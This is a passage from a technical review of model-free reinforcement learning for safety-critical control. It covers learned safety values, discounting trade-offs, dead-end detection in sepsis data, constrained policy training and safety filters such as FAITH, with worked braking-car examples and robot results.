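The grid method reaches this equation by repeated rounds, but it uses the model to find out where each action leads. A learner without a model needs a value for each pair of state and action, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAITH*. Q(x, u) is the worst constraint value if the controller takes the action u now and follows the safest policy afterwards:

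Q(x, u) = max{ h(x), min over u′ of Q(next x, u′) }.

Each recorded step contains a state, an action, a constraint value and the next state. Training moves the network's estimate of Q(x, u) towards the right-hand side, which the learner computes from its current estimates.

For the car at 6 m and 10 m/s, the exact value is Q = 0.5 + 0.1a. Coasting (a = 0) gives 0.5 because the car will end up half a metre inside the obstacle even if it brakes fully from the next step on. Braking at 5 m/s² gives 0, and full braking gives −0.5. Accepting only actions with Q ≤ 0 therefore requires a ≤ −5, the same condition the feasible-set filter imposes, but the controller no longer has to simulate anything.

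### Why adding up costs does not work

Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards or costs over time. Suppose we judge the car by its average distance from the obstacle. If it brakes fully from 10 m/s at 5 m, its successive distances are 5, 4, 3.1, 2.3, 1.6, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5 m, which average 1.5 m. A car parked 10 cm from the obstacle averages only 0.1 m, although it is safe for ever. The average therefore ranks a certain crash above permanent safety, while the safety values, 0.5 for the crash and −0.1 for the parked car, rank them correctly.

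A cost that counts only violations avoids this reversal, but its total is zero for every feasible state, so it gives the learner no signal that its margin is shrinking.

*Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) described additive payoffs as unsuitable for reasoning about safety. Fisac and colleagues instead adapted standard learning algorithms to the maximum over time, which required changing the recursion to make the learning converge. They checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, well beyond what a grid can handle.

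### What the discount does

The exact recursion has more than one solution. For a car parked 3 m from the obstacle, the next state is the same as the present one, so the equation becomes V = max{−3, V}, which any V ≥ −3 satisfies. If the network starts with V = 1 for this state, the updates will leave it there, and the learner will keep classifying a safe state as doomed.

The change that Fisac and colleagues made introduces a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

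V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ max{ h(x), min over u of V(next x) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. The parked car now has only one possible value, −3. More generally, if two networks give different values, one exact update of both multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Such an update is a *contraction*, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point.

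The solution is no longer the safety value, though. Suppose that the constraint value is −1 at every step until an unavoidable and permanent change to +1 after k steps. Every state on the way is doomed, so the true safety value is +1 throughout. Let Vₖ be the discounted value k steps before the change. Then V₀ = 1, and each earlier state has

Vₖ = −(1 − γ) + γVₖ₋₁.

Adding 1 to both sides gives Vₖ + 1 = γ(Vₖ₋₁ + 1), so

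Vₖ = 2γᵏ − 1.

The value is positive only while γᵏ exceeds one half. With γ = 0.99, even a perfectly trained network classifies a doomed state as safe when failure is 69 or more steps away. With γ = 0.9, this happens at 7 or more steps. Discounting can only lower the value, so the errors it causes are always false-safe.

When the car brakes fully from 10 m/s, it covers 1.0 m in the first step, 0.9 m in the second and so on. The discounted boundary is the sum of these distances, with the first multiplied by γ, the second by γ² and so on. It lies at 5.28 m for γ = 0.99 and at 3.72 m for γ = 0.9, compared with 5.5 m without discounting. The effect depends on the number of steps rather than their duration. If the controller ran every 0.01 s, γ = 0.99 would put the boundary at about 3.7 m, nearly as bad as γ = 0.9 at the slower rate.

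### Ways to see further ahead

The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. This improves the solution but makes it harder to reach, because at γ = 0.99 an update may reduce the largest error by as little as 1 per cent. One-step updates also spread information slowly. If a robot falls 50 steps after a push, it takes at least 50 rounds of updates for the fall to affect the estimated value of the state just after the push.

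*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses longer stretches of recorded data instead. For each update, the method draws a random number of steps n, which averages 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. The training target is the largest constraint value recorded in those n steps. With probability δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1, the target also uses the network's own estimate at the end of the stretch.

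The update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and its solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1, so stability and accuracy depend on different parameters. With λ and δ both at 0.99, an exact update removes at least half of the largest error. In the example with the change from −1 to +1, the solution k steps away becomes 2 × 0.99ᵏ(1 + 0.01k) − 1, which stays positive up to k = 166. The remaining errors are still false-safe, because the proof also shows that the solution never exceeds the true value.

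Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, while it followed an already trained walking policy. Random disturbances pushed the simulated robot towards a fall, and in one task it also had to avoid moving obstacles. The table gives the percentage of states leading to a violation that each network called safe:

| Training method | Flat ground | Rough ground | Moving obstacles |
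|---|---|---|---|
| One-step updates, γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99 | 49.31 | 59.68 | 60.47 |
| λ-reachability, λ = 0 | 47.42 | 60.17 | 59.63 |
| λ-reachability, λ = 0.5 | 31.91 | 45.45 | 48.02 |
| λ-reachability, λ = 0.99 | 0.21 | 6.49 | 6.12 |
| Trained on the outcomes of complete runs | 0.09 | 2.71 | 2.05 |

With λ = 0.99, the network's warnings came early enough to cover at least 97.9 per cent of the available time before a violation, compared with about 22 per cent for the one-step method.

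Slow updates probably explain much of the gap. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 hardly changes the exact solution in the −1 to +1 example, yet it cut the errors on flat ground by a third. All the networks trained for 2,000 steps, and longer training might have helped the one-step method.

On the physical robot, the network with λ = 0.99 missed 20 per cent of the states that led to a loss of balance, while the one-step method missed 45 per cent. With moving obstacles, the figures were 31 and 72 per cent. These rates were much higher than in simulation. The best setting for balance was now λ = 0.5, perhaps because noisy sensor readings made distant events harder to predict. Chen and colleagues suggest matching the average stretch to the usual time between a disturbance and a failure.

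#### Discounts that keep the sign

A different kind of discount multiplies future constraint values directly:

V(x) = max{ h(x), γ min over u of V(next x) }.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that the corresponding recursion for reaching a target is a contraction and keeps the sign of the value. They describe avoidance as entirely analogous. In the −1 to +1 example, the value k steps before the violation is γᵏ, which is positive for every k.

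In practice the sign may still be hard to learn. Over unlimited time, the discount shrinks any lasting margin to nothing, so every feasible state has the value 0 and the value no longer shows how much room a safe system has left. A state 100 steps from a violation has the value 0.37 if γ = 0.99, but 0.00003 if γ = 0.9. A network would have to be extremely accurate to tell 0.00003 from 0.

Limiting the horizon also avoids the discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) starts with short horizons and extends them during training, so its recursion needs no discount. The final horizon must then be long enough to expose every doomed state, as with any lookahead check.

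*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assigns a value to arriving safely in a known base set. A policy that arrives after k steps without a violation gets a value of βᵏ, with β below 1, and a policy that never arrives gets zero. For a fixed policy, the discount changes the size of the value but not the set of states where it is positive. A state counts as a failure if the system could stay safe from there but could not reach the base set. Even the exact solution can therefore label safe states as doomed, whereas the ordinary discount can label doomed states as safe.

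### The current policy or the safest one

Chen and colleagues estimate what will happen under one fixed policy, with lower values meaning safer outcomes. The policy's value can never be lower than the safety value, because the safest policy does at least as well. The states marked safe under the fixed policy therefore lie within the feasible set, as Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*.

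For the car at 8 m and 10 m/s, the value is 2.5 under constant half braking and −2.5 under the safest policy. If the car will keep braking at half strength, a monitor should raise the alarm. An engineer asking whether better training could have prevented the crash needs the value under the safest policy. A controller that has both values should switch to a backup policy when the first is positive and the second is negative.

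Early in training, the current policy fails from almost every state, so judging states by its failures makes many feasible ones look doomed. A learner that avoids them all may never discover that a better policy could handle them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) finds this problem, especially in rarely visited states, in an earlier method that relied on the task policy's own probability of failure. Judging each state by the lowest failure value that any policy could achieve lets the learner explore more, and the paper proves that this does not reduce safety if the threshold is suitable.

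The current policy's value also becomes outdated whenever the policy changes. An update meant to improve performance can make the car brake later, so a state that was safe under the old policy may now lead to a crash. But the old value still holds for the old policy, so engineers can keep that policy as a backup.

The safety value does not depend on the current policy, but a network's estimate of it tends to be too optimistic. Suppose a doomed state has ten available actions, each with a true value of 0.1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one action looks safe in 99.9 per cent of cases. Taking the minimum selects such an action, and the recursion passes the error back to earlier states.

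With continuous actions, it is difficult to find the action with the lowest estimated value, so Zhang and colleagues train a second network, the backup actor, to choose it. If the backup actor has not yet learned to brake fully, the estimates will reflect its weaker braking and contain false-doomed errors. During training, these can occur alongside the opposite error.

### Learning from yes-or-no failures

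Some records show only whether the system eventually failed, with no constraint value. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues used such records from intensive care in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021). They adapted an idea that Fatemi and others had proposed in 2019 for learners that explore by trial and error. A *dead end* is a doomed state in a system with random outcomes.

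The condition on actions limits how often a policy may take a risk. If a treatment leads to a dead end or directly to death with probability at least p, the policy must choose that treatment with probability at most 1 − p. For example, if a treatment has an 80 per cent risk of either outcome, the policy may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time.

To apply the condition, they give a learner a reward of −1 for each death and 0 for everything else, with no discount. The negative of a treatment's value is then r, the lowest probability of death that any later course of treatment could achieve. A policy that chooses each treatment with probability at most 1 − r satisfies the condition for every p. A second network estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery, as a check on the first.

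The condition rules out a treatment completely only if that treatment is certain to lead to death. Suppose that at each decision a policy has a 20 per cent chance of choosing a treatment with an 80 per cent risk of leading to a dead end, and otherwise chooses a harmless one. The policy satisfies the condition, but its probability of entering a dead end is 0.16 at each decision and 0.83 over ten decisions. The condition is therefore much weaker than persistent feasibility, which would require the harmless treatment every time.

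#### What the hospital records showed

The data came from 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records had 44 variables, grouped into four-hour steps. There were 25 treatment choices, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. A separate network summarised each patient's history as a state. Fatemi and colleagues set aside 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died for testing.

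In theory, a dead end has a minimum death probability of 1 and a maximum recovery probability of 0. The team set the "red flag" thresholds at 0.25 for death and 0.75 for recovery, seeking to keep both false positives and false negatives low, and compared them with the median estimates over all 25 treatments. A red flag therefore means an elevated estimated risk of death, well short of certainty.

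Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to nonsurvivors, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. It classified 2.7 per cent of nonsurvivors as having entered a dead end up to 48 hours before their recorded death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent. In a test set of this size, these two rates correspond to at most about eight nonsurvivors and five survivors, so an early flag is poor evidence that an individual patient cannot be saved. Flags that lasted longer separated the groups better, with a red flag lasting more than eight hours for 32.6 per cent of nonsurvivors and 0.5 per cent of survivors.

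The results show that the method recognises patients who are likely to die, but not that every treatment would have failed, because nobody tried the other treatments on the same patients. The study also defines death as the last record before an expected death, which includes cases where doctors disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors stop treating patients they think are hopeless cases, the data will show those patients dying whether or not treatment could have saved them. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to assess its advice, and they warn against using it to deny anyone treatment.

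#### Later work on failure signals

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* reintroduces a discount and assumes that every dead end leads to failure within H steps. The lowest achievable failure value is 0 in a safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in a dead end, so any threshold between the two separates them. For H = 100, the gap is 0.37 at γ = 0.99 but 0.00003 at γ = 0.9. A gap that small causes the same practical difficulty as the discount that keeps the sign. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) avoids assuming a fixed H by using a different reward design, but its theoretical guarantee holds only under optimal conditions.

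Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, use no discount. In their recursion for deterministic systems, an action is unsafe if the current state is a failure or if every action at the next state is unsafe. Like the undiscounted recursion for the safety value, this one has many solutions. Castellano and colleagues prove that each solution, except one that labels every action unsafe, defines a controlled invariant set that the system cannot enter from outside.

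For the car, one solution is the feasible set, and another is the set of states from which the car can stop at least 1 m before the obstacle. Under the second solution, a car parked 0.5 m from the obstacle counts as unsafe only because its next state, which is the same state, counts as unsafe. Exact solutions can therefore make false-doomed errors but never the more dangerous false-safe ones.

To avoid the useless solution, the algorithm includes examples that the designer knows to be safe. It trains the network to reproduce every label, recomputes the labels with the new network, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. In preliminary tests on a pendulum, it outperformed the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues. However, the theorem applies to a function that satisfies the recursion in every state, and the algorithm can check only the transitions in its data.

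### The data that locate the boundary

A learner cannot find the boundary of the feasible set from records of ordinary successful operation. Suppose a cautious driver never comes within 20 m of an obstacle while travelling at 10 m/s. The records contain no violation, so a network trained on yes-or-no signals can fit them perfectly by labelling every state safe. Records from a driver who always brakes too late don't locate the boundary either, because they don't show which crashes full braking would have prevented.

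Two runs with full braking would show much more. The run from 5.4 m ends 10 cm inside the obstacle and the run from 5.6 m stops 10 cm short of it, so the boundary lies between those two distances. A useful data set needs failures just outside the feasible set and recoveries just inside it, over the whole range of speeds.

Doomed states are rare in training data unless researchers deliberately include more of them. Fatemi and colleagues had few deaths to learn from, so they filled 2 of the 64 samples in every training batch with the last recorded steps of patients who died. Chen and colleagues began each simulated episode with an event that pushed the robot towards danger.

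Coverage can also get worse as the policy improves, because a good policy stops visiting the boundary. The network may then forget what it learned there. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, lists this forgetting and the large number of samples needed among the main obstacles to guaranteed safety. Zhang and colleagues keep old unsafe and near-boundary transitions in a large store and continue to train on them. On some runs they also let the backup actor take over at random, so that the data include attempts at recovery.

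Collecting failures on a real system may be dangerous or expensive, so most come from simulation. Learning from simulation can lead to more errors on the real system, as it did when Chen and colleagues moved to a physical robot. Sometimes a harmless substitute can replace the real hazard. For the braking car, a painted line can replace the wall, since the learner needs only the distance and the speed.

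#### Learning from a fixed set of records

In *offline* learning, the learner receives a fixed set of records and cannot try new actions. This avoids dangerous experiments but makes the minimum in the recursion harder to estimate, because the minimum is over actions that may not appear in the records.

Suppose the records contain no braking harder than 5 m/s². For a car at 10 m/s, a learner that considers only recorded actions will put the boundary at 10.5 m, although full braking needs only 5.5 m. A learner that extrapolates to 10 m/s² may get the right answer, but if the road is wet and harder braking only locks the wheels, it will make false-safe errors between 5.5 and 10.5 m. Without records of harder braking, the learner cannot distinguish these cases.

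Zheng and colleagues extended the learning of feasible sets to offline data in 2024, according to Yang and colleagues. Rao and colleagues group this work with methods from 2025 and 2026. These methods approximate the largest feasible set with safety values and use generative models, such as diffusion models, or learned models of the environment to keep the task's actions inside it. Rao and colleagues criticise the group because its methods either need repeated computation before each action or compress the result into a faster policy with a weaker safety guarantee.

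A simpler precaution is to discourage actions unlike those in the data. In their humanoid experiments, Zhang and colleagues penalise the backup actor for departing from recorded actions. The penalty reduces extrapolation errors, but it also discourages safe actions that are missing from the data.

### Why a small error removes the guarantee

Every state in a controlled invariant set must have an action that keeps the system in the set. If a network wrongly includes even one doomed state that the system can reach under its controller, permanent safety is no longer guaranteed, however accurate the network is elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their learned value a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate.

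A margin helps, but the filter can still reach a state where it accepts no action. Suppose that the estimate of Q for the car is never wrong by more than 0.1 m, and that a filter accepts only actions with an estimate of −0.1 or below. Every accepted action then has a true value of at most 0 and leads to a feasible state. In that next state, the best action may have a true value of exactly 0 and an estimate of 0.1, so possibly no action passes. If the filter falls back on the action with the lowest estimate, its true value can be as high as 0.2, and the car may hit the obstacle. The test is therefore not persistently feasible, even though the error has a known limit. A larger margin leaves room for more such mistakes before the car is doomed, but does not rule them out. For most trained networks, nobody knows the largest error.

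The structure of the network can rule out some errors. The safety value is never below the present constraint value, h(x), so it equals h(x) plus a correction that is zero or positive. Derajić's networks learn only this correction, so their safe sets never overlap a detected obstacle, although they can still include doomed states farther away.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) recovers a guarantee by treating the learned policy as untrusted and placing it under a separate supervisor. For the car, the supervisor could check each action by simulating the learned backup policy and, like a predictive safety filter, fall back on the last plan that passed. The guarantee then depends on the model used in the simulation. Without such a model, the only remaining evidence is statistical, from testing how often the learned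 set is wrong.

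## Training a policy with feasibility information

A policy trained only to minimise the safety value need not do anything useful. For example, a car can stay safe by never leaving its parking space. A practical policy must also perform a task, so its training must combine the safety value with a reward.

### A goal in two parts

No policy can satisfy the constraint from a doomed state, so "maximise reward while staying safe" has no solution there. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set a different goal for each kind of starting state:

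- From a feasible state, maximise the total reward among policies that satisfy the constraint for ever.
- From any other state, ignore the reward and minimise the worst constraint value.

When the car is 8 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, it may follow whichever plan earns the most reward, as long as it stops in time. At 3 m, it should brake fully to soften the impact.

The feasible set depends only on the sign of the constraint function h, but the second goal also depends on the magnitude of h. If h is 1 for every collision, full braking and coasting from 3 m have the same worst value, so training doesn't favor braking. With h = −d, the worst value is 2.5 under full braking and higher under coasting. The designer therefore needs an h that is larger for worse violations.

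Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states cover the whole feasible set, any policy that meets the constraint from every feasible start is safe throughout the set. But a learner usually maximises an average over starts. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learner can then perform poorly from rare feasible states. Requiring safety from every start would help only if all of them were feasible, which nobody knows in advance. The paper's method identifies feasible starts and learns a policy for them at the same time.

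### A multiplier for every state

A *Lagrange multiplier* sets how heavily constraint violations are penalized, and the algorithm adjusts it during training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual rule, which raises the multiplier while violations exceed the limit and lowers it once the policy is safe.

A single penalty weight for all states can hide failures, just as a limit on expected cost can. In the earlier half-braking example, where 99 of every 100 starts are at 60 m and one is at 8 m, the worst constraint value averages about −49. A weight based on this average would fall to zero, even though the car crashes every time it starts from 8 m.

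Yu and colleagues instead train a network that gives each state its own multiplier, λ(x). Let R(x, u) be the total reward, and Qπ(x, u) the worst constraint value, if the controller takes action u and then follows its current policy π. Each round makes two changes:

- The policy moves towards actions that lower −R(x, u) + λ(x) Qπ(x, u).
- The multiplier λ(x) changes by β Qπ(x, π(x)), where β is a small step size, but never falls below zero.

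At 8 m, λ grows by 2.5β per round while the car brakes at half strength, and falls once the policy brakes hard enough to stop with distance left over. At 3 m, even full braking leaves a worst value of 2.5, so λ grows without limit. The reward there eventually becomes negligible, so the policy minimises harm. Training serves both goals without first identifying the states that are certain to fail. In practice a cap keeps λ finite, and Yu and colleagues prove that the solution approaches that of the two-part problem as the cap rises.

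The multiplier should be finite just inside the feasible set and unbounded just outside it. A smooth network cannot reproduce this jump, so the policy may be too conservative just inside the boundary or too risky just outside it.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle extending beyond its permitted altitudes. The final policy followed the circle closely where the limits allowed and never crossed them. A version with a hand-designed barrier function was also safe but flew only horizontally. However, the method guarantees safety only after training has converged, and it violated the constraint more often early in training because it explored the edge of the feasible set. Training can also be unstable. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a simple test problem, the results varied widely between runs.

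### Returning to safety after a violation

Some systems can recover from a violation. Suppose the chemical reactor with a limit of 355 K is at 357 K. One policy returns it to the permitted range at the next step, and another leaves it at 356 K forever. The worst violation is 2 K under both, so an objective based on the worst value does not favour the policy that recovers.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection and propose RESPO, which minimises the discounted sum of violations instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sum is 2 for the policy that recovers and 11 for the one that does not. The sum also gives the learner a better signal, because it falls whenever any violation shrinks.

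They prove that if some policy can return a deterministic system to safety in finite time, the optimal policy for their objective does so too, with the smallest possible discounted sum. This requires a discount factor close enough to 1. Suppose recovery adds 20 to the discounted sum in total, while staying outside the limits adds 1 per step before discounting. Staying outside forever adds 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so recovery gives the smaller sum only at 0.99.

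RESPO also allows for random outcomes. A network p(x) estimates the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint. Its training target is 1 during a violation and γ p(next x) otherwise. If C(x, u) is the discounted sum of violations, the policy moves towards actions that lower

(1 − p)(−R + λC) + pC.

The objective is the usual trade-off between reward and constraint violations weighted by a multiplier where p is 0, and it counts only the violations where p is 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to (1 − p)C, so it stops growing in states where the network predicts certain failure.

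The network p learns from the behaviour of the current policy, so it has to learn more slowly than the policy. Otherwise it treats the failures of a poor early policy as unavoidable. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier becomes very large before p can limit it. Ganai and colleagues raised and lowered the learning rate by factors of up to 100 and found that either change reduced the reward.

In six simulated tasks, RESPO gave the best balance of reward and violations, though it did not eliminate violations in every task. In one task, the 2022 method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. A conventional method whose only constraint was zero expected cost had few violations but earned almost no reward.

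### Updating each region separately

Multipliers guarantee nothing about the policies that training produces along the way. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid them by repeating three steps:

1. Compute the reward value of the current policy.
2. Find the region from which the current policy stays safe for ever.
3. Update the policy. Inside the region, choose the action with the highest reward value among those that keep the next state in the region. Outside it, choose the action that minimises a measure of failure F, which is zero wherever the current policy stays safe for ever.

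Step 3 selects an action that leads directly into the region wherever one exists, so the procedure is the inside-out recursion with a reward added. The region never shrinks. If the car begins with constant half braking, the region covers every feasible distance at 10 m/s within ten updates.

Yang and colleagues prove that the reward value inside the region never falls and that the largest error in F is multiplied by at most γ each round. The proof assumes a deterministic system, finitely many states and exact calculations. Their version for larger systems uses networks and sets F = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. It treats a state as feasible if F is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a state therefore counts as feasible if its first violation is 230 or more steps away.

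The network version had no violations on four control tasks, while every competing method had some on at least one task. On robot navigation tasks with many more inputs, its violations were close to zero but not zero.

This choice of F is a poor guide once a collision is unavoidable. If the car is 3 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, it hits the obstacle at the fourth step whether it coasts or brakes fully. F is γ⁴ either way, so training on F does not favor braking. Yang and colleagues note that the choice of F does not affect the policy inside the feasible region. A designer can therefore choose a measure that also ranks collisions by severity, such as the discounted sum of violations.

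### What a filter costs in reward

A filter can take over the task of enforcing safety, so that the policy behind it learns from the reward alone. Many researchers have assumed that such a filter slows learning or lowers the reward a policy can reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a *perfect filter* does not lower the reward a policy can eventually reach. In every feasible state, such a filter meets two conditions:

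- Whatever the policy proposes, the filter applies an action that is certain to keep the next state in the feasible set.
- If the proposed action already does this, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem assumes that every training run starts in the feasible set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It has three parts:

- No training run violates the constraint, however bad the policy is.
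- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
- If a policy earns within ε of the best possible reward behind the filter, then the policy and filter together earn within ε of the best safe policy.

The third part holds because the filter allows only safe actions and leaves those actions unchanged. This means no policy behind the filter can earn more than the best safe policy, and the best safe policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. So the highest reward achievable with the filter equals the highest a safe policy can achieve without it.

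The conditions do not specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one. A minimal-change filter is therefore good enough, even though it is short-sighted, if the policy is trained with the filter in place. From 8 m, for example, a policy penalized for the square of the applied acceleration can learn to propose 6.67 m/s² from the start. The filter then never intervenes, and the total penalty is 667 instead of 950. Similarly, the robot stuck behind a round obstacle can learn to propose a sideways velocity.

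A policy trained without the filter does not learn to adapt to it. It may repeatedly propose actions that the filter rejects, which can make the system oscillate.

#### Where real filters lose reward

The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best *safe* policy. If the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe, any method that enforces the constraint will receive less reward than an unconstrained learner.

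A filter adds a further loss when it rejects safe actions. Under the overly strict rule d ≥ 0.5v², for example, training can't produce a policy that passes a marker 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. If a filter keeps the system inside a smaller controlled invariant set and allows every action that stays in it, then by the same argument training can find the best policy that never leaves that set. The loss depends on how much more reward a policy could get by using the rest of the feasible set.

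A perfect filter requires the exact feasible set, and Oh and colleagues say that computing it on a grid is practical only up to about six continuous state variables. For a simulated car-like robot with more than 40 observed variables, they instead learned a safety value and a backup policy. They tested two filters on two driving tasks, with five training runs for each combination.

One filter relied on the learned value and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two learners without a filter. The other filter simulated each proposed action followed by the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the robot came to a safe stop. This filter allowed no violations. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered learners.

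The theorem does not cover how quickly a policy learns. When the robot had to drive fast around a circle near a wall, the simulation-based filter made learning much faster, probably because it prevented unproductive collisions. The filter helped less when the robot had to reach a fixed goal, since the shortest route was often safe without it.

### When no action is safe

The theorem does not cover doomed states, because it requires every run to start in the feasible set. In a doomed state, a minimal-change filter has no allowed action to choose from, so its optimisation problem has no solution. The system's next action then depends on how the engineers handle that error. For example, if the software sends a command of zero, the car coasts into the obstacle.

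One remedy is to switch to a backup policy. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter searches for the closest action that its learned safety value accepts, and switches to a learned backup policy if it finds none. The backup also helps when a safe action exists but the search misses it.

Zhang and colleagues avoid a separate mode for doomed states in FAITH. They train a network to output a correction to the proposed action that minimises

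‖u − u_proposed‖² + λ max{0, Q(x, u) + δ},

where Q is the learned safety value of an action, δ is a safety margin and λ is a penalty weight that increases during training. If some action passes, a large enough λ makes the filter choose an action that passes with little change. If none passes, the second term is positive for every action, so a large λ makes the filter favour the least harmful one. They prove that the predicted harm then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two available actions. The bound assumes that the network minimises the expression exactly.

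Suppose the car is at 5 m and 10 m/s, the policy proposes coasting, and δ is zero. The safety value for an acceleration a is 1.5 + 0.1a, so even full braking only lowers it to 0.5. The filter brakes at λ/20 m/s², up to the limit of 10. With λ = 100, it brakes at 5 m/s², and the car ends 1 m inside the obstacle even if it brakes fully from the next step on. With λ = 200, it brakes fully from the first step, and the car ends 0.5 m inside the obstacle.

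As with the linear penalty on slack, a weight that is too low can cause an avoidable crash. At 6 m, the filter brakes hard enough only if λ is at least 100. Lowering λ from 200 to 100 makes no difference there, but lowering it to 50 reduces braking to 2.5 m/s² and makes a collision certain.

### How FAITH performed

In FAITH, the task policy's actions pass through the filter during training, and the policy receives only the task reward. The filter stays fixed during each policy update and then continues its own training. The theorem of Oh and colleagues would apply if the filter were perfect, but the learned filter is an approximation.

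#### A test with known answers

In their simplest test, a point moves along a line with position p and velocity v. The controller sets its acceleration between −1 and 1 and must keep p between −1 and 1. Both p and v start at random values between −1 and 1, so every start satisfies the constraint.

Full braking from velocity v takes a distance of v²/2. A point moving to the right is therefore doomed if p is greater than 1 − v²/2. At each velocity, the doomed positions form a strip of width v²/2, and over all velocities from 0 to 1 these strips have an area of

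∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6.

Starts that move left add another 1/6. The square of possible starts has an area of 4, so the doomed fraction is (1/3)/4, or one in twelve. We would therefore expect about 341 doomed starts in the 4,096 test runs, and Zhang and colleagues report 350. Even a perfect controller would violate the constraint in about one run in twelve, so they report the two groups separately.

The least possible harm from doomed starts is an average overshoot of 0.15, which full braking achieves. At velocity v, full braking gives overshoots spread evenly between 0 and v²/2. Integrating the overshoot over the doomed strips gives ∫₀¹ v⁴/8 dv = 1/40, and dividing by their area of 1/6 gives 0.15. FAITH's average was 0.1499, the same as the exact optimal controller's.

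The reward was highest at positions −2 and 2, outside the permitted range, so the policy always had an incentive to leave that range. FAITH still had no violations from feasible starts. Its return was −220.64, compared with −219.37 for the optimal controller. A learner with a penalty of 100 times the violation caused as little harm as FAITH from starts where a violation was unavoidable, but FAITH had the highest return of the methods with no violations from feasible starts.

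Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and tested the safest of three late versions from each run, so the results do not show how much safety varied during training.

They also removed or changed parts of FAITH:

| Version | Safe from feasible starts (%) | Return | Mean worst violation from doomed starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100.00 | −220.64 | 0.1499 |
| Policy not trained behind the filter | 97.52 | −230.45 | 0.1660 |
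| No data from the backup policy | 83.87 | −221.63 | 0.1505 |
| Twice the maximum penalty weight | 100.00 | −221.42 | 0.1499 |
| Half the maximum penalty weight | 99.99 | −220.45 | 0.1609 |
| A quarter of the maximum penalty weight | 0.01 | −208.23 | 0.3313 |

The collapse at a quarter of the weight probably has the same cause as in the car example, where the filter's correction becomes too small once the weight falls below a threshold. Here the reward pushes the point towards the boundary in every run, so a slightly weak correction nearly always leads to a violation. In a second task, where a robot drove around a circle, the same change reduced safety only from 100 to 95.31 per cent. Halving the weight is a practical check, because if safety changes, the original weight was too close to the threshold.

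Without backup data, the results varied widely between runs. With three runs, a mean of 83.87 and the reported standard deviation of 27.92 are possible only if two runs were almost perfectly safe and the third was safe from about 52 per cent of feasible starts. One successful training run is therefore weak evidence that a safety network trained this way is reliable. Without records of the backup policy, the network has to estimate the value of actions that are rare in its training data.

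Training the policy behind the filter mattered more in the circle task, where the return fell from 19.20 to 8.96 without it. A new policy trained behind a finished FAITH filter did about as well as the original in both tasks, so engineers may be able to reuse a filter when they retrain the policy.

#### A humanoid robot near people

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of regions representing people. The robot walked at a commanded velocity in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. They compared FAITH with the walking policy alone and with a barrier filter that treats the robot as a point whose velocity the controller can set directly. A higher gain in the barrier filter lets the robot approach the region faster.

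| Method | Walking: safe (%) | Walking: return | Pushed: safe (%) | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37 | 2428 | 21.53 | 123.2 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95 | 2094 | 84.52 | 115.5 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95 | 2182 | 83.35 | 116.3 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71 | 2362 | 78.56 | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95 | 2365 | 85.45 | 80.0 |

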